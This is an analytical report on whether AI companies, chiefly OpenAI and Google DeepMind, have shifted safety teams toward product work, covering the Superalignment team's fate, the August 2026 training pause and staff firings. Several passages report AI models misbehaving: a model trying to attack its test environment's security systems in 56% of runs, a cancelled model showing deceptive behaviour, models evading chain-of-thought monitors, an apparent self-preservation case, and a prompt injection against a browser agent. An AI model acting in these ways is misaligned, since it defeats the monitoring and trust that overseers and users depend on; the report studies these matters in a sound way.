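where a and b are how fast each task gets more tiring as she does more of it, and c is how much an hour on one adds to the cost of the next hour on the other. The bottom of the fraction is positive, so everything turns on c. When c is positive, stronger rewards drain the unmeasured task gradually. When it is zero they leave that task alone. When c is negative, the two kinds of work help each other, and rewarding one produces more of both.

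OpenAI's argument for integration roughly requires c to be negative. Chen told the Financial Times that combining research with real-world deployment speeds up feedback and learning and makes the science more rigorous, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026). He was talking about research in general, but the same could be true of some safety research. A test harness that Birch builds for a launch might save the researcher a month on her logs, but it is much less likely to save her the 48 staff-weeks that the extra launches took.

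The result can also fail when staff care about the unmeasured task for its own sake, as many safety researchers do. A term v(u) added to the payoff can represent the satisfaction the researcher gets from the log study, with each further hour adding a little less. She then moves hours toward refusals only until the satisfaction from her next hour of research equals α, so some of the research survives. Raising α reduces that research, and a large enough α ends it, but a company with devoted staff can get away with bad metrics for quite a long time.

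Researchers at AI companies get salaries, shares and occasional promotions, and as far as outsiders know, none are paid per refusal. α therefore has to stand loosely for any reward that follows from a good score. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their model best suited to piece rates and commissions over a short period, and acknowledged that they were applying it more broadly. Some evidence from ordinary businesses supports it. They cite studies showing that electronics companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives.

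So employers often seem to understand the problem. They can weaken the rewards or, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, give the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else. An AI company that gives the same people refusal targets and open-ended research has either overlooked this well-known problem or decided to accept it.

### Budgets and promotions follow

Research on large models needs a lot of computing power. When the Birch researcher asks for enough to repeat her log test on 20 versions of the model, her manager suggests that the request would be approved faster if the refusals group could use the results too. The advice is sensible because one purchase would serve two teams. But after several budget rounds, the projects without a product partner end up small. Hiring also favors shared work, because a manager can more easily justify hiring someone two departments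 want.

Evidence of this kind of pressure comes from OpenAI, though it does not specifically concern safety teams. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the company was moving resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. TechBriefly adds that researchers on other kinds of model had their requests refused or cut back, and links the shift to a December 2025 "code red" memo in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, called for improvements to ChatGPT. The affected projects included the image generator DALL-E and the video generator Sora. Much safety research concerns language models, so it may have fared better.

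The best-known example among safety teams is OpenAI's superalignment team. It was promised 20% of the company's computing power but got 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to a New Yorker account reported by Tech Brew. Its co-leader Jan Leike wrote of "struggling for compute", according to Lawfare. Neither account shows that the team would have got more by offering something to the product teams, so that part of the step is a guess, though a fairly natural one.

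The researcher would feel the redirection personally when she came up for promotion. A colleague who worked on refusals could show the committee a chart of refusals falling and a warm letter from the head of product. She would have to explain why it was good that her own best result delayed a launch by two weeks.

Public evidence about how AI companies promote safety staff is scarce. The closest is an interview that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, gave to Fortune for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He said that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what the majority thinks and on "the incentives that the people are under". He was explaining why AI companies conclude that they ought to win the race to AGI, and did not mention promotion committees. But if incentives can change what people believe as well as what they do, devoted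 staff offer less protection than they seem to. The researcher may come to think that refusals were the important safety problem all along. In the model, v would then fall while α stayed the same.

### Objectors leave, and the company hires for the new job

Or she resigns, and her manager writes a job advertisement based on what the team now does, asking for experience with launch evaluations and refusal training. The new hire may be excellent at the job, but he has never heard of the log study, and nobody is left on the team to bring it up.

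The evidence that safety staff leave is much better than the evidence about who replaces them. Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI remained by August 2024. He thought the others were "sort of individually giving up", though he couldn't speak for all of them. Some researchers from the dissolved superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists another group of departures two years later, including the heads of ethics and of safety systems, but the list doesn't show why they left.

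Dismissals are even harder to interpret. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026, soon after she opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT, but the timing doesn't establish that her opposition was the reason. The company accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tech Brew (2026) summarises.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They fear that the way the company handled the firings has made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the firings were not about safety concerns. The letter partly supports the idea that safety teams lose the people who object. But the researchers also write that staff could disagree openly until the week of the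 firings, which is hard to reconcile with the "chilling effect" on publishing that Kokotajlo described in 2024.

Their careers also fit the theory poorly. Jasmine Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025, after the first wave of departures, and helped lead its work on safety cases. Mikita Balesni had studied misalignment at Apollo Research, an outside group, and continued that work at OpenAI. Tomek Korbak investigated why the written reasoning of the newest models had become harder to monitor. Customers would not have asked for any of this work. Korbak and colleagues also mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so concern about the speed of development persisted after the 2024 resignations.

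The one small piece of evidence about hiring is that Robinson was advertising for a "safety transparency editor" less than a month before he quit, according to 华尔街见闻. The post sounds as if it was created because of the launch reports, but one advertisement can't show what OpenAI was hiring for in general. Testing this step properly would require the job descriptions of the people who left and of their successors.

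### Drift or decision?

Nobody at Birch wanted less safety research at any point. The same may be true at OpenAI. When Johannes Heidecke left as its head of safety systems, Gizmodo considered whether talk of coordination was a cover for trimming safety procedures to release products faster, and found no direct evidence that it was.

But people can shift a team's work on purpose and in good faith. Managers may have compared the two kinds of work and judged present harms more urgent. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager is hurting someone now, and a manager could reasonably put that ahead of odd behaviour in 6 of 2,000 runs. In 2024 Goldman named prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, who thought the safety community exaggerated the threat to humanity. Altman told the New Yorker that his own "vibes" are at odds with much of traditional AI safety, according to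 Tech Brew's summary of the interview. A manager with such views would reject Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that the job is worthless without the unmeasured task. Letting that task dwindle would then be a choice, and the manager would think it a good one. Leike seems to have seen the shift as a dispute over priorities. When he left, he wrote that "much more of our bandwidth" should go to preparing for the next generations of models, according to Axios.

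If research time is drifting away, it should fall in quarters with many launches and recover somewhat in quieter ones. A deliberate shift should show up as a drop on a particular date, probably with a memo, and the time shouldn't come back when launches slow down.

They also differ on which present harms get attention. A manager who really thinks present harms are more urgent should assign people to those that fall on outsiders, such as the aunt whose nephew wants a persuasive letter about her house. Under drift, the team works on whatever customers complain about. The publication counts by Strauss and colleagues fit drift better, because the companies' counts came much closer to the universities' on accuracy than on misinformation or medical uses. But the same pattern would appear if managers had deliberately chosen to please customers.

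Old commitments can also help distinguish drift from a deliberate decision. Someone who decides against a project normally closes it and moves the staff, whereas in a drifting team the project stays on the plan with nobody working on it. The superalignment team was promised 20% of the computing power and received a small fraction of that. This looks like drift, but the same thing would have happened if an executive had decided against the team and preferred not to say so.

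The most direct test would be to show managers the fall from 68 staff-weeks to 20 and see what they do. If they are surprised and hire people or protect some research time, nobody had decided on the cut. If they defend the new figure, they either chose it or are happy to have it.

There is evidence that OpenAI made deliberate choices, but they don't match the rival account very well. TNW reports that Altman told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business, which looks more like a response to competitors and a coming stock market listing than to urgent harms. The August 2026 changes were also deliberate, and they moved effort toward safety. The shortage of time that Robinson complained about is different because, although OpenAI's executives chose to release models faster, nothing they have published suggests that they also worked out how much safety research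 they were prepared to lose.

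## What happened to OpenAI's safety teams between 2023 and 2026?

In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to the problem that its new Superalignment team would work on. It disbanded the team ten months later. By August 2026, it had closed two more groups and moved its safety teams under a research executive. Accounts differ on whether it had also broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. Many departing staff thought the company was not careful enough, while OpenAI has mostly described the changes as bringing safety closer to the models.

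### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team with four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Like Christiano, they expected RLHF to fail on such systems. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to have it do the rest of the research. They would check that system by using other AI models to help people judge its work, searching automatically for bad behaviour and its causes inside the model, and deliberately training misaligned models to see whether their methods detected the misalignment.

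OpenAI presented this as an addition to its existing work on making ChatGPT and other current models safer. No customer was asking for it, because the systems it concerned did not exist yet.

OpenAI's compute pledge was looser than most later accounts suggest. The company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to aligning superintelligence over four years, so the amount would not grow as it bought more chips. The compute was also not promised to the new team alone. That team was OpenAI's main research bet, but the company expected many other teams to contribute.

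*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never got close to that share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. The sources said senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

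One source said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the promised 20% of computing power. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The New Yorker's later figure of 1% to 2% would be at most a tenth of the promise under the first reading and at most two-fifths under the second. Under the third, OpenAI was still on schedule when it closed the team. The percentage also depends on which total is used. If the company's total computing power had doubled since the pledge, 2% of the new total would equal 4% of the old one.

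Outsiders therefore can't calculate how far OpenAI fell short. The refused requests are harder to excuse. A company might delay its spending until the fourth year because chips are scarce in the first, but if it planned to spend later, it would have little reason to disband the team before the first year ended.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough standing to win arguments about its budget. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. If the five are right, Superalignment suffered partly because its leader had lost a power struggle, which could also happen at a company with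 no products.

When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He knew what his team had requested and received, but he may have known less about how OpenAI used the computing power it refused them. After he resigned, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in reply and said the company had to keep strengthening its safety work to match each new model. They called for "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. So the two sides roughly agreed on the direction of the change but not on whether it was wise.

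The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* treats Altman's later remark about his "vibes" as his explanation of why so many safety researchers left. Tech Brew reports that in the same New Yorker interview, he said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

What the 25 did next is mostly unknown. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who belonged to the team while on leave from his university, described it as "being split up and merged into other teams". In *Openness on OpenAI*, he said he planned to spend his last months there on safety, for example by getting watermarking into use. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that lets other people recognise AI-written text. Customers who want to pass the text off as their own would prefer not to have one, so although this was work on the product, it was not product reliability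 work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who estimated how many of the AGI safety staff had left, told Vox that he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". He could see which colleagues were leaving, but knew less about how each team spent its time.

Others may have kept quiet for financial reasons. Kahn reports that OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back shares already earned by former employees who criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never tried to enforce it. Even so, the lack of many public complaints before May 2024 is poor evidence that staff were content.

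### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team advised on whether OpenAI and the wider world were prepared for AGI. On leaving, Brundage said that neither was, and that no other leading AI company was either. As a senior policy adviser, he was well placed to judge how executives thought about the long term. He wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and did not complain that his staff had been moved onto product work.

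Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, left soon afterwards. She told colleagues that with him gone and the team dissolved, she could do more for safe AGI from outside. But she was also glad that OpenAI had supported neglected and slightly odd areas of research. Her own work had included digital sentience (whether software could have feelings), a topic that would do little to help sell ChatGPT. In 2026, she testified that the company had become more product-focused.

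Steven Adler, another safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI. He called the race toward AGI a "very risky gamble", according to *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025). He was criticizing competition between companies, and his criticism would apply even to a company whose safety teams were working on the right problems.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is often mistaken for Superalignment's successor. Gizmodo wrote that it seemed to be the successor, and TNW stated this as fact in July 2026. A month later, TNW omitted Mission Alignment from its list of the safety structures OpenAI had dismantled.

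OpenAI created Mission Alignment in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Superalignment, despite the similar name, was trying to solve a technical problem. OpenAI closed Mission Alignment in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. He left in July. Treating the team as Superalignment's successor counts the same research as cut twice. Closing it may still have done some harm, since a company under commercial pressure could benefit from having a few people whose job is to bring up the mission.

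The economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in the same period. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counts at least four prominent people who publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week. Hitzig explained in the New York Times that she objected to advertising in ChatGPT. She had helped shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, so her account is good evidence of the company's commercial direction, but not of its safety teams' daily work.

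### Safety moves under research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who was already vice-president of research and head of alignment. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, replacing Johannes Heidecke and reporting to Glaese. Mark Chen explained the change to staff in a memo that Wired's Zeff saw.

Chen wanted to give safety staff an earlier role in decisions and to deal with "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", which he attributed to faster training and releases. There is a good argument for involving safety staff sooner. If a safety team discovers a week before launch that a model conceals its mistakes because of how engineers scored its answers months earlier, a proper fix means repeating much of the training. A safety team member present when the engineers chose the scoring might have caught the problem while it was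 easy to correct.

Glaese's double role shows why critics worried about the merged teams' independence. She is now responsible for both the progress and the safety of research, so a safety researcher who wants a month's delay must ask someone whose own projects it may hold up. The worry remains despite Chen's wording, because a team can help shape a launch decision without the power to block it.

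However, the safety teams may not have had much independence to lose. By TNW's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed them under a research lead. Glaese also came from alignment, not the ChatGPT business. Zeff notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the week of the change, even though it acknowledged that the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

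Several other people with safety or ethics roles left that summer. Axios lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been at OpenAI for less than a year. One of its sources described the wider executive departures, including the chief revenue officer's, as an overdue clearing out of underperformers. Axios also cites a Wired report that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation.

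### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

The Preparedness team had already been unsettled for a few years. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as its head in 2025 and became an intern in a group working on healthcare uses of AI. An OpenAI spokesperson said at the time that he had worked closely on the next version of the Preparedness Framework, and that the company had put all its safety governance under an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which Agarwal chaired. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* notes that the company still had a head of Preparedness after the July merger.

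Scandinaro soon left the job. By August, when the Financial Times reported that the team had been disbanded, he had moved to studying AI systems that improve themselves. TNW reported that the company, which was expected to list on the stock market, called the change streamlining.

An OpenAI spokesperson denied the Financial Times report, telling TNW that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. TNW, which had repeated it, conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

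Both accounts could be describing the same arrangement. Three specialists who report to one safety chief are a team on an organisation chart, even if they sit with different groups of engineers and rarely meet. It matters more whether anyone compares their findings. Suppose a model falls just short of the threshold for cyberattacks and just short of the one for biological weapons. Each specialist could reasonably clear it, but someone looking at both results might ask whether the company wants to release a model so close to both thresholds. TNW worries that no single team now sees all the risks together, though OpenAI would presumably answer that Jain does.

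TNW also makes the case for splitting up the work, because warnings filed with a central risk team can go unheeded, and specialists who sit beside the engineers learn about problems sooner. OpenAI has not published enough about how its specialists work for outsiders to tell whether splitting up the work has helped.

### The pause of August 2026

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls it the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI described several pauses, though many accounts report only one. The details come from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), its 18 August announcement on pacing model development, and its *Path to Astra* (2026).

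| What OpenAI stopped | Its reason | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | To secure research environments and extend monitoring | After two weeks |
| Work on its next model, Astra, that fell short of new security requirements | On 7 August it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities | As each piece of work met the requirements |
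| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | To gather more evidence of alignment and set higher standards for the training environment | 28 August |

Only the halt to Astra work follows clearly from the Preparedness Framework, which Forlini describes as committing OpenAI to pause development at the critical threshold. The reason for the two-week pause is less clear. On 18 August OpenAI cited both the hack and Astra, but it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In September it wrote that the two-week pause had followed the hack and was meant to harden the training systems. OpenAI also concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. The framework did restrain the company, but the earlier attack contributed.

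OpenAI reported that the pause delayed its research, and estimated that the new monitoring required about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. Space in the newly secured environments was limited, and the company moved safety and alignment work there first. In 2024, members of the Superalignment team had said that OpenAI gave their work lower priority than other work.

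OpenAI also set a rule for pausing internal work. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, including unreleased models. OpenAI previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It has not made public how often teams have paused work under the rule.

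A sceptic could point out that the interruption was short and that work on customer products continued throughout. OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the company first said it couldn't rule out critical capabilities.

But a short delay may be enough if the safeguards work, and OpenAI published some evidence that they did. It used the hardest tasks from the cyber evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI ran the test itself, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

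Four weeks later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor expected in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October, after its researchers raised concerns about internal tests. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that Jain told the Wall Street Journal the model fell short of the company's standards. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a similar account from the New York Times.

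This is better evidence of stop authority than the August pause, because OpenAI gave up a product without pressure from an outside victim. It still doesn't show who made the decision. Jain explained it, but executives may have agreed with her for commercial reasons, since customers don't want a deceptive model either.

Alignment research also continued after Superalignment closed. OpenAI credited Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, ranging from changes in the earliest stage of training to more consistent grading during reinforcement learning. It also gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created for independent research. By comparison, experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face hack alone had probably cost OpenAI $4 million to $15 million. None of this shows how many people at the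 company work on controlling future systems, or whether that number has risen or fallen since 2023.

### The resignation and the dismissals of October 2026

David Robinson's essay in The Atlantic appeared the same week as reports of the cancelled launch. Robinson had overseen launch reports and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). In the essay, he argued that the problem was the company's culture, rather than calling for better rules.

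He wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which rely on slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, in a passage that Constantin quotes. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

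Some readers suspected Robinson's motives. 凤凰网 quotes one who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they own and have sold. That would be useful to know, but wealth mainly explains why a person is free to speak. The cancelled launch is a more serious problem for Robinson, because it shows the company taking care even when that meant giving up a release. He could reply that catching one bad model doesn't prove the pace is safe. His essay is about haste, and he did not accuse OpenAI of turning its safety staff into product staff.

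OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni at about the same time. The company told NPR that they had violated policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

The three describe the events differently. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, while it investigated the Hugging Face hack. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said OpenAI had objected to how much he talked to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang said she had accidentally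 opened an executive's email, using access the executive had once delegated to her for recruiting. She said she had asked IT to remove the access, and that she reported the mistake within minutes.

The letter from Korbak and colleagues praises the openness they had known at OpenAI, which doesn't fit a story of steady decline since 2024. They write that the company had also encouraged them to draw on outside experts, and they count the Hugging Face investigation and that summer's work with external auditors among their proudest achievements. This praise makes their alarm more credible, since they don't seem to have held a grudge. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to avoid developments that would make models harder to monitor, and to spell out how employees may work with outside groups. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, an unnamed research leader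 "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

Joshua Achiam, who had left in July, took a position in between. According to 凤凰网, he did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked, but he thought it crucial to know what kind of information OpenAI accused these researchers of mishandling. That seems right, because most employers would have fired them for passing trade secrets to people with no need for them, but if they gave METR what it needed for the investigation, OpenAI dismissed at least one of them for doing his job. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the information was.

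### Which events count as redirection?

Superalignment comes closest to redirection when judged by agenda, measures of success, stop authority and coverage. OpenAI created the team to work on systems that did not exist yet, refused it computing power, and said on closing it that safety work should concentrate on the models then under development. Altman and Brockman described this change of agenda openly. It is still not a clear case of redirection, because testing a model under development can mean looking for either catastrophic capabilities or needless refusals, and no public record shows which kind of work most of the 25 staff moved on to.

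OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, and neither is known to have taken up product work first. It lost policy advice when it closed AGI Readiness and a small group of advocates for its mission when it closed Mission Alignment. The October firings involve a dispute about confidentiality and outside contact. They could make the remaining staff less willing to object, which would weaken the safety teams without redirecting them to product work.

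In August and September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of its unreleased models, gave safety staff shared authority to stop internal work, and cancelled a commercial launch. These decisions complicate the argument that its safety teams have become product reliability teams, even if it took a serious attack to prompt some of them.

The July merger can't be classified yet. Chen linked it to faster releases, which could mean that launches were taking over the agenda or that OpenAI was sensibly trying to involve safety staff sooner. The reported break-up of Preparedness is just as unclear, because OpenAI hasn't explained whether the team's specialists can delay a release when the research leaders around them disagree. There is also no public evidence of how OpenAI measured success for any of these teams, so we can't tell whether it promoted safety staff during these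 three years for finding dangerous behaviour or for getting launches out on time.

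## What happened at Google, Anthropic and xAI?

Google has moved its AI ethics and safety staff three times since the start of 2024, most recently into the division that handles lobbying. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy on when it would stop training, and the owner of xAI said his company did not need a safety department. OpenAI is not alone in changing how it handles safety, but few of these changes look like a simple move toward product work.

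### Google's responsibility teams

In January 2024 Google split up its Responsible Innovation team, about 30 people who checked internal projects against the company's AI principles. The team's founder, Jen Gennai, had just left her role. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a copy of a Wired article, reports that Google moved 90% of the staff to trust and safety, which fights abuse of its services. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that the change left employees doubting the company's commitment to responsible AI. The transferred staff still reported up to the same top executives, though, because both teams were in the global affairs division.

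A larger change came in April 2024, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in *Building for our AI future* that he was moving the Responsible AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently joined trust and safety. The move was part of a wider reorganisation meant to help the company work faster, and most of Pichai's reasons for moving the safety staff concerned products. He wanted a stronger "feedback loop between models, products, and users" and more testing of whether answers were accurate and responsive to users' prompts, which is product reliability work. He also promised more red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, and this can serve either safety or product reliability. The note shows what Google wanted from these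 teams in 2024, but not how the teams then spent their time.

By 2026 DeepMind had an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people. It tested Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studied chatbots' psychological effects on users, according to *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report by Erin Woo. Customers wouldn't have asked for much of this work, partly because people who have come to depend on a chatbot for company may be among its most satisfied users.

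In early August, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman, and Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over the lab. Google said in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would work on "strategic and global AGI matters" and advise the lab's new leaders. Staff in London wondered whether power was moving to Google's headquarters in California, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). The article's description of the reaction inside DeepMind as "very mixed" comes from one anonymous engineer.

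Later that month Google told the responsibility team that it would move to global affairs, which runs the company's lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September. Staff told their managers that the move would weaken their independence and make it harder to see what the teams building Gemini, Google's main family of models, were doing. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they feared becoming worse at detecting threats. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down. The company said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

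The transfer is well documented because the Journal saw the internal email announcing it. The fears are harder to weigh because they come from unnamed staff and were predictions about an arrangement that had not yet started.

These predictions are still plausible. Suppose the team finds that heavy users of a chatbot are becoming more isolated, in the same month that colleagues are telling legislators how much it helps lonely people. A manager might, without suppressing the finding, ask for another six months of data or suggest that the team study something else next. This would not strictly be redirection, because lobbying is not product reliability work, but it could change the team's agenda just as thoroughly. The team might come to judge its work by how well it supported what Google was telling governments.

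The move may still have an advantage, because global affairs doesn't build Gemini and its managers are presumably under less pressure to ship the next version on time. Critics of OpenAI's July merger wanted that kind of separation from product teams. But separation only helps if the safety team can still examine models early and make someone act on what it finds, and the staff expected to lose early access, among other things.

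Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published six months before the transfer, says that DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". The responsibility team has therefore left the organisation whose forum decides whether to release the models the team tests. The team may still have a say in those decisions, but another Google body with an interest in long-term risk, the AGI Futures Council, only makes recommendations. Its members are senior managers and board members of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

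The same report includes an example of how closely Google ties safety to its products. When Gemini acts as an agent in the Chrome browser, a second model called the User Alignment Critic vetoes any action that doesn't match what the user intended. This helps protect the user if a web page contains hidden instructions telling the agent to send someone the user's passwords. It does much less to protect other people from a user who means harm.

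### DeepMind's AGI safety group

DeepMind also has an AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which describes itself as the lab's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. In a 2024 discussion under *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a member of the team put its size at 30 to 50 people, depending on whom you count. The team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, nearly doubling in under two years.

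This group has openly moved toward product work, for its own reasons. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that it now focuses more on "landing things in production". It used to avoid work on Gemini's current priorities because they took a lot of effort and "seemed poor analogies for future risks". Now its Deep Alignment researchers look for projects likely to carry over to future systems, then work with the Gemini teams to put them into the released models.

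Shah and Farquhar think today's models probably resemble the ones that will substantially speed up AI research, so progress in aligning current models should help with aligning those later ones. Early choices may also be hard to undo later. If AI takes over AI research soon, a near-future version of Gemini will be doing that research, and it will need to be aligned before then.

The argument depends heavily on later models resembling current ones. If they differ in the ways that matter, the group will have spent several years only improving Gemini. Measuring success by what lands in production is also a risk. A Gemini team has to accept each project, and one that makes the model safer but slightly worse to use will be harder to place. The group doesn't look much further ahead than this work requires. In the interview transcribed in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, Shah said it often plans for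 "somewhere between three months and five years".

Much of the group's other work would be of little use to a product team. It studies whether people can catch a misbehaving model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The written reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. But the group argues that a model can't complete a hard enough task without writing its reasoning down, so a plan for serious sabotage should leave traces. It has tested this by having models try to evade monitors, and has worked out when engineers can train on the reasoning without making it unreadable. The group and Google's security teams have also built monitoring into AI agents that the company uses internally. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on controlling misaligned models up to July 2024, and DeepMind has since published a roadmap for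 doing so.

The group also investigates suspicious behaviour to find out whether a model meant harm. In one case a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, and the researchers traced this to ambiguous instructions. A product engineer might have rewritten the instructions without investigating, and that would have been the right fix. The investigation was still worth doing because nobody could have known beforehand that the instructions were the cause.

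Working close to the product has brought the group some clear benefits. Its interpretability researchers had worked largely on sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. These gave mostly negative results on practical tasks, so the researchers changed direction and later helped to put probes into Gemini to help detect misuse. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. Installing the probes meant changing many parts of Google's systems, which a group that kept away from production probably could not have done. Shah and Farquhar say the company's safety framework also helped, by making Google start on such defences well before it needed them.

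Responsibility for that framework has also spread from the group, which did much of the work itself in 2024, to "a huge number of teams across Google". That may mean more people take severe risks seriously, but it raises the same doubt as the scattering of OpenAI's preparedness staff.

### Anthropic

Anthropic divides the work roughly as Holmstrom and Milgrom would advise. Its Safeguards team handles misuse of released models by writing usage policies, building classifiers and acting against abusive accounts. Alignment researchers, including Jan Leike, who joined after leaving OpenAI, study whether models deceive people or resist control. The alignment researchers should therefore be less likely to spend their time on complaints about refusals.

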